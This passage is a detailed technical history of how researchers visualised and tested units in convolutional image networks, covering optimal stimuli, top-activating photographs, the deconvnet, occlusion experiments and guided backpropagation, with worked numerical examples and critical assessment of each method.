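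The example unit there comes from a network with one such layer and 16 channels, trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Its receptive field is 10×10 pixels, because it pools 3×3 positions of an 8×8 filter. The optimal stimulus looked like a Gabor function. The five best-tolerated directions included shifts, rotations and changes of size. The least tolerated change turned the pattern's edges in opposite directions, so they were no longer parallel. The unit therefore tolerates a line at a somewhat different angle but responds much less when the edges stop forming a line, which the optimal stimulus alone could not have shown.

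The companion page also shows units with random weights. Some had optimal stimuli that looked like gratings, but the changes they tolerated best were usually a messy mixture rather than a clean rotation or shift. Tsai and Cox cite a mathematical explanation for the gratings from Saxe and colleagues. For a single convolutional layer, even one with a random filter, the optimal stimulus is close to a Gabor pattern whose stripe width matches the strongest frequency in the filter. A tidy optimal stimulus is therefore poor evidence that training has shaped a unit, and the unit's invariances are better evidence.

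### A face-selective unit and its favourite photographs

Another way to picture a unit is to run a collection of images through the network and display those that excite it most. This needs no gradients, and using real images avoids the artificial inputs that Berkes and Wiskott warned about. Erhan and colleagues saw three difficulties: it isn't clear how many images to show, somebody has to work out what they have in common, and only part of each image may have caused the response.

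Le, Ranzato and colleagues used this display together with an optimised image on a much larger scale in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012). They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled 200×200-pixel colour frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned to reconstruct its input while keeping its pooled responses sparse. It had nine layers in three stages, and each stage consisted of filtering, pooling and an adjustment for local contrast. Each filter covered a small region, but units at different positions did not share weights, so the network was not convolutional in the usual sense.

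To look for a face detector, they tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces and the rest chosen at random from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded the highest accuracy in telling faces from other images.

| Method of detecting faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
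| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training on images without detected faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The unit and threshold were chosen using the test images, which inflates the accuracy, but the untrained network had the same advantage and scored only about two percentage points above constant guessing. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when faces were removed from the training images, which also suggests that the unit had learned from faces, not just from skin colours or rounded shapes found elsewhere. Faces were not especially common in the training data, since a standard face detector found them in fewer than 3% of randomly sampled 60×60 patches.

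Le and colleagues printed the 48 test images that most excited the best unit, along with an image optimised to excite it by gradient steps at a fixed norm. They concluded from both that the unit had learned the concept of a face. They also noted that top images may reflect noise in a particular collection, and that optimisation may stop at a local optimum.

These weaknesses differ enough for each display to check the other. More than a third of the test images were faces, and they came from a different collection than the distractors, so a unit that responded to something typical of that collection, such as a centred portrait, could also have had faces among its top images. But the optimised picture was made without any test images, so the choice of test images cannot explain its resemblance to a face. A single optimised picture might be the result of a lucky or unlucky search, but the 48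 photographs show that real images excite the unit too.

Neither display shows how selective the unit is. An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,800 mistakes in 37,000 images, and the top 48 images are the least likely to include them. The best units for cats and human bodies reached about 75% and 77%. The top images for the body unit were all black and white, but only because the body test set was. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) raised a further doubt in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them.

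Le and colleagues tested the face unit's invariances by enlarging, shrinking and shifting ten photographs of faces, and by using ten series of photographs of heads turning in depth. The unit's average response was robust to all these changes. They did not use the Hessian, which in full would have 14.4 billion entries for a 200×200 colour image (120,000 input values). Their method tests only the transformations they chose, but it covers larger changes than a calculation around a single optimum.

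### Where the search falls short

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximisation requires a careful choice of starting image, but they reported no experiment on this. Erhan and colleagues' results contradict their claim for small images and support it for patches of 20×20 pixels. The 2012 study did not compare starts, so it does not show whether its large optimised images were reproducible. Tsai and Cox repeated their searches from random starts for this reason, and noted that no method can guarantee finding the best image for a function like a unit's response. But if a unit really responds to several different patterns, getting different images from different starts is useful, as long as they are all shown.

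Zeiler and Fergus also objected that a single optimum gives no information about invariance. Berkes and Wiskott had made the same point and offered a remedy, which Le and colleagues extended to other networks in 2010. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this work but argued that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for a quadratic approximation. The published successes do not refute this argument, because Berkes and Wiskott's units were exactly quadratic and so needed no approximation, and the tiled network's example came from a single layer with a 10×10 receptive field.

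Zeiler and Fergus were probably right about higher layers, because a calculation around one optimum cannot find another optimum far away, such as the opposite polarity of the two-pixel edge detector. It would probably also have missed the flowers that excited Yosinski and colleagues' apparent dog-face channel.

A more basic problem is that a network made only of convolution, rectification and max pooling is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero at almost every image, so the Hessian can't distinguish directions that change a unit's response slightly from those that change it a lot. The tiled network avoided this problem because its squares and square roots make the response curve smoothly.

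Other methods study invariance without a quadratic approximation. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009) uses numerical tests instead of pictures, and reports that invariance grew modestly with depth in stacked autoencoders trained on natural images and substantially more in convolutional deep belief networks. In a talk at Microsoft Research, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan, then a doctoral student, described new tools for displaying a whole range of images to which an upper-layer unit is invariant. According to Tsai and Cox, this work searched for images far from the optimum instead of relying on the Hessian.

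Tsai and Cox's own method searches for the most exciting image at a fixed angle from the optimum, then repeats the search at larger angles up to 90°, starting each time from the previous result. It uses only the unit's responses, so it could in principle also work on a biological neuron. Cadena (2018) later searched for a batch of images together, looking for ones that all excited the unit strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. For the two-pixel unit, a batch of two would contain both polarities. Cadena applied the method to VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, and found that some units even in early layers responded almost equally to stripes of any phase.

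Zeiler and Fergus used existing photographs instead of searching for an optimal image. For each channel, they took the nine strongest activations across a set of ImageNet photographs. These can come from quite different patterns, which a calculation around one optimum could not connect, but they only show variations that occur in the collection. A crop of each photograph does not show which part of it caused the activation, so they also projected each activation back to the pixels.

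## The deconvnet: projecting single activations back to pixels, 2013

AlexNet's success in 2012 made it more urgent to find out what the middle layers of a convolutional network had learned. A combination of five such networks failed to put the right category among its five best guesses for 16.4% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with about 26% for the best other type of entry. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 500,000 units (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012), but nobody could say how these produced the result. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, called this lack of understanding "deeply unsatisfactory" because it reduced the design of better networks to trial and error.

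Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional network also outperformed Zeiler's own 2011 deconvolutional network. Trained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, it reached 86.5% and 70.6% accuracy with 30 training images per category, compared with 71.0% and 33.2% for the older network. Much of the advantage came from ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, since the same network trained on Caltech-101 alone reached 46.5%. Only the older network's downward path remained in use, as the deconvnet.

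### From one activation down to the pixels

The deconvnet starts from a trained network, a photograph and one activation to be explained.

1. Run the photograph forwards through the network. At each max-pooling step, record in a switch which position had the largest activation.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero.
3. If the path down passes through a pooling step, unpool with the recorded switches.
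4. Rectify the result.
5. Filter with the transposed weights, which gives a reconstruction of the layer beneath.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reconstruction consists of pixels.

Transposing the weights means using the same connections in the opposite direction. Each unit passes its value back to its inputs, multiplied by the weight each input had on the way up, and values arriving at the same input are added together. A program can do this by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the channels as usual. The deconvnet applies rectification because activations in the original network are never negative after rectification, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. It has no step corresponding to AlexNet's adjustment for neighbouring channels.

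For a unit in the fifth convolutional layer, the whole path is

ŷ = F₁ᵀ R U₁ F₂ᵀ R U₂ F₃ᵀ R F₄ᵀ R F₅ᵀ z₅,

where z₅ is the fifth layer with all but one activation set to zero, Fᵀ is filtering with transposed weights, R is rectification, and U is unpooling. There are only two unpooling steps because AlexNet has no pooling between its third, fourth and fifth layers. The 2011 network had nearly the same downward path, without the rectification, but it had to search for the activations at the top. Here a single forward pass supplies them.

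A small network that takes a row of five pixels as input can illustrate the procedure. Its first layer has a "brightening" channel with the filter (−1, 1), which responds to steps from dark to light, and a "darkening" channel with the filter (1, −1), which responds to steps from light to dark. Pooling keeps the larger activation in each pair of neighbours. A second-layer unit responds to bright bars. It has a weight of 1 on brightening at the left and on darkening at the right, and a weight of −1 on darkening at the left and on brightening at the right.

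| Step | Narrow bar | Wide bar |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Brightening channel, rectified | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Darkening channel, rectified | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| Pooled brightening; pooled darkening | 3, 0; 0, 3 | 3, 0; 0, 3 |
| Activation of the second-layer unit | 6 | 6 |
| Back through the second-layer weights | 6, −6; −6, 6 | 6, −6; −6, 6 |
| Brightening, unpooled and rectified | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
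| Darkening, unpooled and rectified | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 6 |
| Reconstructed pixels | 0, −6, 6, 6, −6 | −6, 6, 0, 6, −6 |

The reconstruction of the narrow bar is a bright bar with dark margins, in the right place. For the wide bar, the reconstruction shows only the two edges, and the middle pixel is mid-grey because no first-layer unit responded there. The values of −6 halfway down come from the unit's negative weights. They would show that a dark bar inhibits the unit, but rectification sets them to zero. The dark margins remain because the negative weights of the first-layer filters produce them in the last step, and the deconvnet does not rectify the pixels.

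The deconvnet has no weights of its own and involves no training. Zeiler and Fergus also stressed that its pictures are not samples from a model, because there is no generative process. A deep belief network can generate a new digit that fits an active unit, whereas a deconvnet only traces an activation back to the pixels of the photograph that produced it.

### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

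As with the 2011 network, the two pictures in the table differ only because their switches differ. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this dependence, writing that the switches are peculiar to one photograph, so the reconstruction "resembles a small piece of the original input image", with its structures weighted by how much they contribute to the activation. In his doctoral thesis of January 2014, Zeiler went further and wrote that the reconstruction *is* a small piece of the original image.

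Doubling the activation at the top doubles every value on the way down, because filtering and unpooling are linear and rectification preserves any positive factor. The activation therefore sets only the contrast of the picture. The picture's shape depends on the filters, which are the same for every photograph, and on the switches, which vary from one photograph to another. If one channel gives nine different pictures for nine photographs, all the differences in shape come from the switches, apart from effects at the image border.

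The number of switches grows quickly with depth. A first-layer unit has no switches below it, so its projection is always its own filter. In Zeiler and Fergus's final network, a second-layer unit receives 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 pooled values, each with a switch that has nine possible settings. A fifth-layer unit depends on up to 7 × 7 × 256 = 12,544 switches from the second pooling step and 33 × 33 × 96 = 104,544 from the first. That is about twice the number of colour values in its receptive field, which measures 139 × 139 pixels and so contains 57,963. Rectification makes many of the switches irrelevant, but they can still carry much of the photograph's detail into the reconstruction.

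An earlier experiment by the same two researchers suggests how much the reconstructions depend on the positions selected during pooling. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), they used a deconvnet to project the whole third layer of a three-layer convolutional network back to pixels at once. The network picked one activation at random from each pooling window, with a probability proportional to its size. For a photograph of a horse, the reconstructions resembled those from ordinary max pooling, which keeps the largest activation and preserved many of the edges. They differed only in small local distortions as the chosen positions varied. When all positions in a window were equally likely, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if the change affected the lower layers. Average pooling, which selects no position, gave no discernible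 structure.

This does not prove that the positions alone carried the horse's shape. The positions were set during the forward pass, so choosing them evenly also meant passing on weaker activations and many zeros. But the result agrees with the tests of altered switches in the 2011 network, where sharp edges also depended on the stored positions. The sharp outlines are therefore weaker evidence about the unit than which parts of the photograph appear and which fade out.

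### Nine pictures for each channel

Zeiler and Fergus ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through their trained network and chose channels at random from the second to fifth layers. They projected each channel's nine strongest activations back to pixels separately and printed the resulting pictures beside the corresponding patches of the photographs. Choosing the channels at random prevented them from showing only the most impressive ones.

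They also tested the layers without visualisations, by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations and measuring its accuracy on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, and on Caltech-256, with 60.

| Layer | What the pictures showed | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor-like edges and soft colours | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | 66.2% | 39.6% |
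| 3 | Textures such as meshes, and printed text | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% | 65.6% |

The rising accuracy fits the impression that higher layers are more specific to kinds of object. It doesn't show whether any particular channel detects dogs' faces, because the classifier uses all the channels in a layer together.

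The most instructive channel was one in the fifth layer whose nine patches appeared to have little in common. The foreground objects differed, and a person looking only at the patches would have struggled to name the feature. The projections left out the objects and showed the grass behind them. In this case the filters clearly added information by selecting the grass. A display of the most strongly activating photographs, like the one Le and colleagues used for their face detector, could not have separated the grass from the objects.

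According to the 2013 text, the pictures also reconstruct little of the background because it is irrelevant to predicting the class. The grass channel is an awkward exception. Training rewards anything that helps tell categories apart, and grass plausibly makes some animals more likely than kitchen equipment. The 2014 conference version omits the remark about the background.

Some structures in each picture had much more contrast than others. In a channel that responded to dogs' faces, for example, the eyes and noses stood out. Zeiler and Fergus described this as an exaggeration of the discriminative parts, reasoning that a network trained to distinguish categories should learn features that distinguish them. However, a projection follows connections downwards from one unit and contains no information about how the layers above use that unit. It can show that the nose contributed strongly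 to an activation, but not whether the activation helped the network recognise a dog.

Individual layers were less essential than the sequence from edges to whole objects suggests. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it. Without the third and fourth layers, the error rose from 18.1% to 22.1%, and without the two fully connected layers near the top, it rose to 22.4%. Only when they removed all four did it rise much further, to 50.1%. A network can apparently manage without separate layers for textures and animal parts, though the remaining layers may then learn some of those features themselves.

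The nine pictures give only a limited view of a channel's invariances, because they come from the nine photographs, out of 50,000, that activate it most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues' apparent dog-face channel also responded to flowers, but in this display it would have looked like a pure dog detector.

### Early edges and late objects

The deconvnet can also show how features develop during training. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for 70 epochs, or passes through the training images, and saved it at eight points from the first epoch to the 64th. For a random selection of channels, they projected the strongest activation in the training set at each point back to pixels. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. They concluded that such a network must be trained until it has fully converged.

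The early result agrees with later measurements by Ricci and colleagues, who found that AlexNet's Gabor shapes had formed by about 10,000 training steps. This is roughly one epoch, with 1.3 million images in batches of 128.

The timing of the upper layers' development is less certain. Each picture is projected from whichever photograph excites the channel most at that point in training, so a small change in the weights can switch the photograph and make the picture jump. The photographs that most excite a higher channel vary more in appearance, so its pictures would change more even if its weights changed no faster. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged the jumps. They also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling, and the features may have sharpened at those points rather than after a fixed amount of training. Projecting the same photograph at every stage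 would have separated changes in the network from changes in the choice of photograph.

### Repairing the 2012 design

The best-known practical use of these pictures was to improve AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus saw two problems in the first two layers of their copy. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second-layer pictures contained false patterns, known as aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of four.

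Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a repeating pattern. Suppose an image contains stripes that repeat every five pixels. As a filter slides across them, its weighted sum rises and falls with the same period. With a stride of four, the filter is applied at positions 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, which are 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels into the cycle. The sampled responses therefore repeat every 20 pixels, as if the stripes were four times as wide. Samples taken every four pixels represent stripes correctly only if the stripes have a period of at least eight pixels. With a stride of two, the minimum is four pixels, so the stripes in this example are represented correctly.

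Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the second-layer pictures no longer showed the aliasing. On the 50,000 validation photographs, the right category was missing from a single network's top five guesses 16.5% of the time, down from 18.1%. The error for its single best guess fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

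It is unclear how much the deconvnet contributed to this improvement. The missing middle frequencies were visible in the first-layer filters, which can be viewed without a deconvnet. Only the evidence of aliasing came from the projected images. The new design also used a stride of two in the second layer's convolution and connected all the channels in layers 3 to 5, which Krizhevsky had split between two processors. Its first layer had four times as many units as AlexNet's and needed about 1.6 times as many multiplications, despite the smaller filters, so some of the gain may have come from more computation.

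Zeiler and Fergus made another change to training after seeing, again in ordinary pictures of the filters, that a few first-layer filters had come to dominate the rest. Whenever the root-mean-square size of a filter's weights exceeded 0.1, they scaled it back to 0.1. They described this as crucial, particularly in the first layer, where the pixel values run from roughly −128 to 128.

An early version of the 2013 text and Zeiler's thesis report almost the same error with a different network. Their best network still had 11×11 filters and a stride of four, but more channels in its third, fourth and fifth layers. The following validation errors for single networks come from these two texts and the later version.

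| Channels in layers 3, 4 and 5 | 11×11 filters, stride 4 | 7×7 filters, stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 384, 384 and 256 | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| 512, 1,024 and 512 | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Widening the middle layers, which did not require visualisations, helped about as much as redesigning the first two. In the wider network, the redesign reduced the error by only 0.4 percentage points. The four networks may have differed in other details of training, so the table is not a controlled experiment. Still, the table suggests that the 1.6-point gain was one of several improvements available at the time, and that the gains overlapped.

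The results of the 2013 ImageNet challenge give a similar impression. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus's joint entry had an error of 13.5%, and Zeiler's separate entry under the name Clarifai won with 11.2%, or 11.7% without additional training data. The descriptions of both entries say that deconvnet visualisations helped to choose the architecture. But Andrew Howard, whose description mentions no visualisation, reached 13.6% by altering the training and test images in more ways and combining networks that worked at different resolutions. The visualisations were evidently useful to Zeiler, but the results cannot show how he would have done without them.

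### Covering parts of the photograph

A picture may look convincing and still misrepresent what excited the unit. To check, Zeiler and Fergus found the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to a photograph, then slid a grey square across the photograph and ran the network again at each position. Each time, they recorded the channel's total activity, the probability the network assigned to the correct category, and the category with the highest probability.

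In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest channel's projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In other photographs, activity also dropped sharply when the square covered the part shown in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponded to the structure that stimulated the channel, and that this validated their other projections.

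The test confirms only that something in the covered region excited the channel. Because the square covers the lines and textures in the picture together with everything else nearby, the test cannot confirm that those particular lines and textures were responsible. An unprocessed crop of the dog's face would have passed equally well.

Part of the agreement is also unavoidable. The deconvnet uses the unit's own connections in reverse, so it can draw only in the unit's receptive field, and pixels near the centre of that field have the most routes in both directions. Even a picture with quite misleading detail would therefore tend to appear in roughly the right place. A more demanding test would cover only the parts of the field that the picture leaves out and see whether the activity hardly changes. For the grass channel, that would mean covering the animal and leaving the grass. One could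 also feed the projected picture back into the network to see whether it excites the same unit, as Erhan and colleagues had done with their optimised images.

The conference paper also includes only three examples and the thesis four, with one channel for each. That is a small basis for validating hundreds of pictures from other channels and layers, especially since the test used only the fifth layer.

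The same experiment is more informative about the classifier, because it shows that the strongest channel need not be the one that matters most. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel damaged the classification most. In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest channel responded to the faces, while the classification depended on the dog. The thesis adds an ambulance, for which the strongest channel responded to the front wheel but the output depended on many parts of the vehicle. A deconvnet picture of a strong activation can therefore show something that has little influence on the network's output, despite Zeiler and Fergus's suggestion that such pictures implicitly reveal the discriminative parts.

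In a related experiment in the 2013 text, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network treats the same part of different dogs consistently. They covered the left eye in each of five frontal photographs of dogs, noted which activations rose and which fell, and measured how often the direction of change differed between pairs of dogs. They repeated this for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog.

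| Covered part | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In the fifth layer, covering an eye changed the activations more consistently than covering a random part, which suggests that the network represents eyes similarly across dogs. But in frontal portraits, the eyes also tend to be in similar places. Each fifth-layer unit has a fixed position, so covering the same place in two photographs affects many of the same units, whatever is there. Covering the same random place in every photograph would have controlled for this. In the seventh layer, where units no longer have positions, the difference nearly vanished. The 2013 text suggests this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds, and the thesis adds the loss of spatial layout as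 another reason.

### What changed in the conference version

The 2014 conference paper omits the experiment with dogs' eyes and the measurements of how activations change when a photograph shifts, grows or rotates. It also describes the method more carefully, changing the 2013 claim that transposed filters invert the convolution to "approximately invert". Transposed filters are an exact inverse only in special cases. In the five-pixel example, they reconstructed a bar of brightness 3 as values of 6 and −6.

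The later version also acknowledges a general shortcoming of the deconvnet, which shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer. A layer may represent something only through a combination of channels, as the two first-layer units in the two-pixel example do with the sign of an edge. Projecting each unit separately would give two correct pictures without showing what the pair represents. The omission is deliberate, since the method isolates a unit by setting the other activations to zero.

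The most important addition is a comparison with back-propagation. Zeiler and Fergus noted that their procedure resembles sending a single strong activation backwards through the network to calculate its gradient with respect to the image. However, the deconvnet skips the adjustment for neighbouring channels and handles rectification differently. It removes signals that are negative on the way down, whereas back-propagation removes signals reaching units that were inactive on the way up. In a footnote, they reported that they had tried back-propagation's rule and found the pictures "significantly less clear". They chose the rule that gave clearer pictures, though these may still not show accurately what the unit computed.

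## What backward projections show: gradients, guided backpropagation and tests, since 2013

Zeiler and Fergus chose the deconvnet's rule for rectification because it gave clearer pictures than back-propagation. Other researchers later worked out why, and tested whether the clearer pictures contain more information about the unit.

### Three rules for the way down

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman compared the deconvnet with back-propagation layer by layer. Let f be the activation to explain and Xₙ the input to layer n in the forward pass. In the backward pass, layer n receives the signal Rₙ₊₁ from above and passes Rₙ down. In back-propagation, Rₙ is the gradient ∂f/∂Xₙ.

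At a convolution with the filter K, both procedures compute

Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ ∗ K̂,

where K̂ is the flipped filter. At a max-pooling step, back-propagation sends the signal only to the largest activation in the window, because a small change to any other would leave the pooled value as it was. The switch records that same position, so the deconvnet sends the signal there too. The procedures differ only at rectification:

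back-propagation: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1(Xₙ > 0),

deconvnet: Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1(Rₙ₊₁ > 0).

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so back-propagation blocks signals at inactive units and the deconvnet blocks negative signals. In 2014, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation:

Rₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · 1(Xₙ > 0) · 1(Rₙ₊₁ > 0).

The two-pixel edge detector |x₁ − x₂| is enough to show the effect. For the pixels (3, 1), its first filter gives 2 and its second gives 0 after rectification. The backward pass can start with a signal of 1, since a larger value would change only the contrast. Both second-layer weights are 1, so a signal of 1 reaches each first-layer unit. Backpropagation and guided backpropagation block the signal at the inactive second unit, so only the first filter contributes, producing the pattern (1, −1). The deconvnet passes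 both signals because both are positive, and the resulting patterns, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), cancel.

Guided backpropagation differs from backpropagation only when an active filter inhibits the unit, as can happen in max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂). With pixels x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the filters give 2 and 1, the unit's response is 1, and the backward signals reaching the filters are 1 and −1.

| Rule | Edge detector, pixels (3, 1) | Unit with an inhibiting filter, pixels (3, 1) |
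|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The gradient (1, −2) is correct for small changes. Brightening the right pixel lowers the response twice as fast as brightening the left one raises it. The other two rules leave out the inhibiting filter, so they miss half of the right pixel's effect.

Back-propagation also works from any layer, including the fully connected ones at the top. Simonyan and colleagues used it to make saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of a category. They took the gradient of the score and kept its largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. Combined with a program that segments images by colour, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, although the network had been trained without object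 locations. The winning entry, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%. The gradient contains information about where an object is, but the maps are fuzzy and speckled, so sharper alternatives became popular.

### A network without switches

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, needed a new rule because they had replaced every pooling layer in their network with a stride-two convolution. On CIFAR-10, this change lowered the error of their best design from 9.74% to 9.08%. On ImageNet, a larger version nearly matched AlexNet with a sixth of the parameters (41.2% error against 40.7%, counting only the top guess).

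Without switches, the photograph affects only the contrast of a deconvnet picture. Springenberg and colleagues therefore tried to picture features independently of any photograph. This worked for the first three layers, and they found Gabor patterns only in the third. In higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp or recognisable structure.

They attributed this to invariance. In their account, a higher unit responds to different patterns, so no single picture can represent it unless a photograph selects one of them. The edge detector's blank picture is an extreme case.

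Pooling can supply the missing selection. Suppose the same two filters slide over a row of three pixels, (1, 3, 1). The filter (1, −1) gives 0 and then 2, and the filter (−1, 1) gives 2 and then 0. If a unit adds up all four values, the deconvnet sends a signal of 1 to every position, and everything cancels. If max pooling first keeps the larger value in each channel, the switches direct the signals to the two active positions, and the picture becomes (−1, 2, −1), a bright spot with dark sides, which is also the gradient. However, switches don't fully replace a record of activity, because a switch points to some position even when the whole window is inactive.

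Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures of the higher layers with or without switches. To compare all three rules, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides of their trained network with 2×2 max pooling, which provided switches. For four photographs, they projected the strongest activation in each of the top layers. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures, and the deconvnet failed completely without switches. Adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet that had pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation was cleaner there too. They described its reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but they judged them by eye and had no measure of what had excited the units.

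### How little the chosen unit matters

If a projection describes a unit, choosing a different unit should change it. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through AlexNet and kept its switches and its rectification masks, which record which units were active. They sent three signals back along the same path: one from the most active unit, one from another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially when the signals started near the output. This held for the deconvnet, backpropagation and guided backpropagation's rule.

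The network's layout makes projections from the last pooling layer appear to focus on one part of the photograph, because central pixels have more routes to the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi found much the same fading towards the edges in a network with random weights. When they amplified the faint values, the picture extended across the unit's whole receptive field.

They also compared eight backward procedures, combining four treatments of rectification with two of pooling, to find what made a picture sharp. Edges appeared only when the procedure removed negative signals during the backward pass. The masks made the edges crisper, and the switches helped only slightly. With guided backpropagation's rule, the picture stayed clear even when each pooled value went to the centre of its window, a change that had made edges jittery in Zeiler's 2011 network.

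Switches nevertheless carry more information about the photograph than masks do. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained separate networks to reconstruct images from a layer's output using switches, masks or both. Reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches than with masks, and using both reduced it by a further 15%. They compared this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records the positions of an image's waves but not their strength. An image with its original phases but random wave strengths still shows recognisable outlines, much like a deconvnet picture.

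Sharper pictures did not help locate objects more accurately. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 photographs in which objects had been outlined by hand. They computed each method's map from AlexNet and passed it to a segmentation program. The score is the area inside both the program's outline and the hand-marked one, divided by the area inside at least one of them.

| Starting map | Score |
|---|---|
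| Gradient | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation's rule | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| The same soft blob for every photograph | 46.3% |

The segmentation program seemed to favour diffuse maps, so the small gap between the first two means little. The deconvnet hardly improved on a blob that does not depend on the photograph, and it classified fewer individual pixels correctly than the blob. Its pictures of high layers showed edges almost everywhere. The other two rules emphasised the foreground object, but they did so regardless of which unit the signal came from.

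Mahendran and Vedaldi produced deconvnet pictures that looked less sharp than those of Zeiler and Fergus. They suspected that the networks differed, but could not obtain a copy of the original network to check.

### Why random filters return the photograph

To explain guided backpropagation's behaviour mathematically, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed an untrained network in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. The network had one convolutional layer, rectification and a fully connected output layer, with every weight drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. They showed that if such a network has enough filters, guided backpropagation from any output approximately returns the input image.

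The argument concerns a single patch y. Its part of the picture is a sum of filters wᵢ, each multiplied by its weight Vᵢ to the output. A random filter is active if it points to the same side as the patch, so that wᵢ·y > 0. The parts of the active filters that are perpendicular to y point in all directions and average out, but the parts along y are all positive and accumulate. If c is the spread of the weights, and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

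(c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

which is the patch itself at a standard strength. The average has the same size for a faint patch as for a strong one, so the image returns with its local contrast evened out.

For example, take the two-pixel patch (3, 1) and twelve filters of norm 1 that point towards the hours on a clock face. Six are active and add up to (3.73, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. All twelve add up to (0, 0). The three rules select different terms from this sum.

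| Rule | Filters in the sum | Output weights | Result for many random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | active ones | positive only | approximately the patch |
| Back-propagation | active ones | both signs | noise |
| Deconvnet without pooling | all | positive only | noise |

With max pooling, the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the position with the largest value in a pooling window is usually active. The match is imperfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

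Their experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat supported this. In a random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, guided backpropagation reproduced the cat, while the deconvnet produced noise until they added max pooling. This result depends on small filters. A 7×7 colour patch has only 147 values, so 256 filters cover its possible directions fairly well. Guided backpropagation also produced noise when 4,096 random units each received the entire photograph. Even with 70,000 such units and a photograph shrunk to 64×64 pixels, the picture was worse than with 64 convolutional filters. In a random version of VGG-16, a 16-layer network for classifying photographs, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the cat in fine detail.

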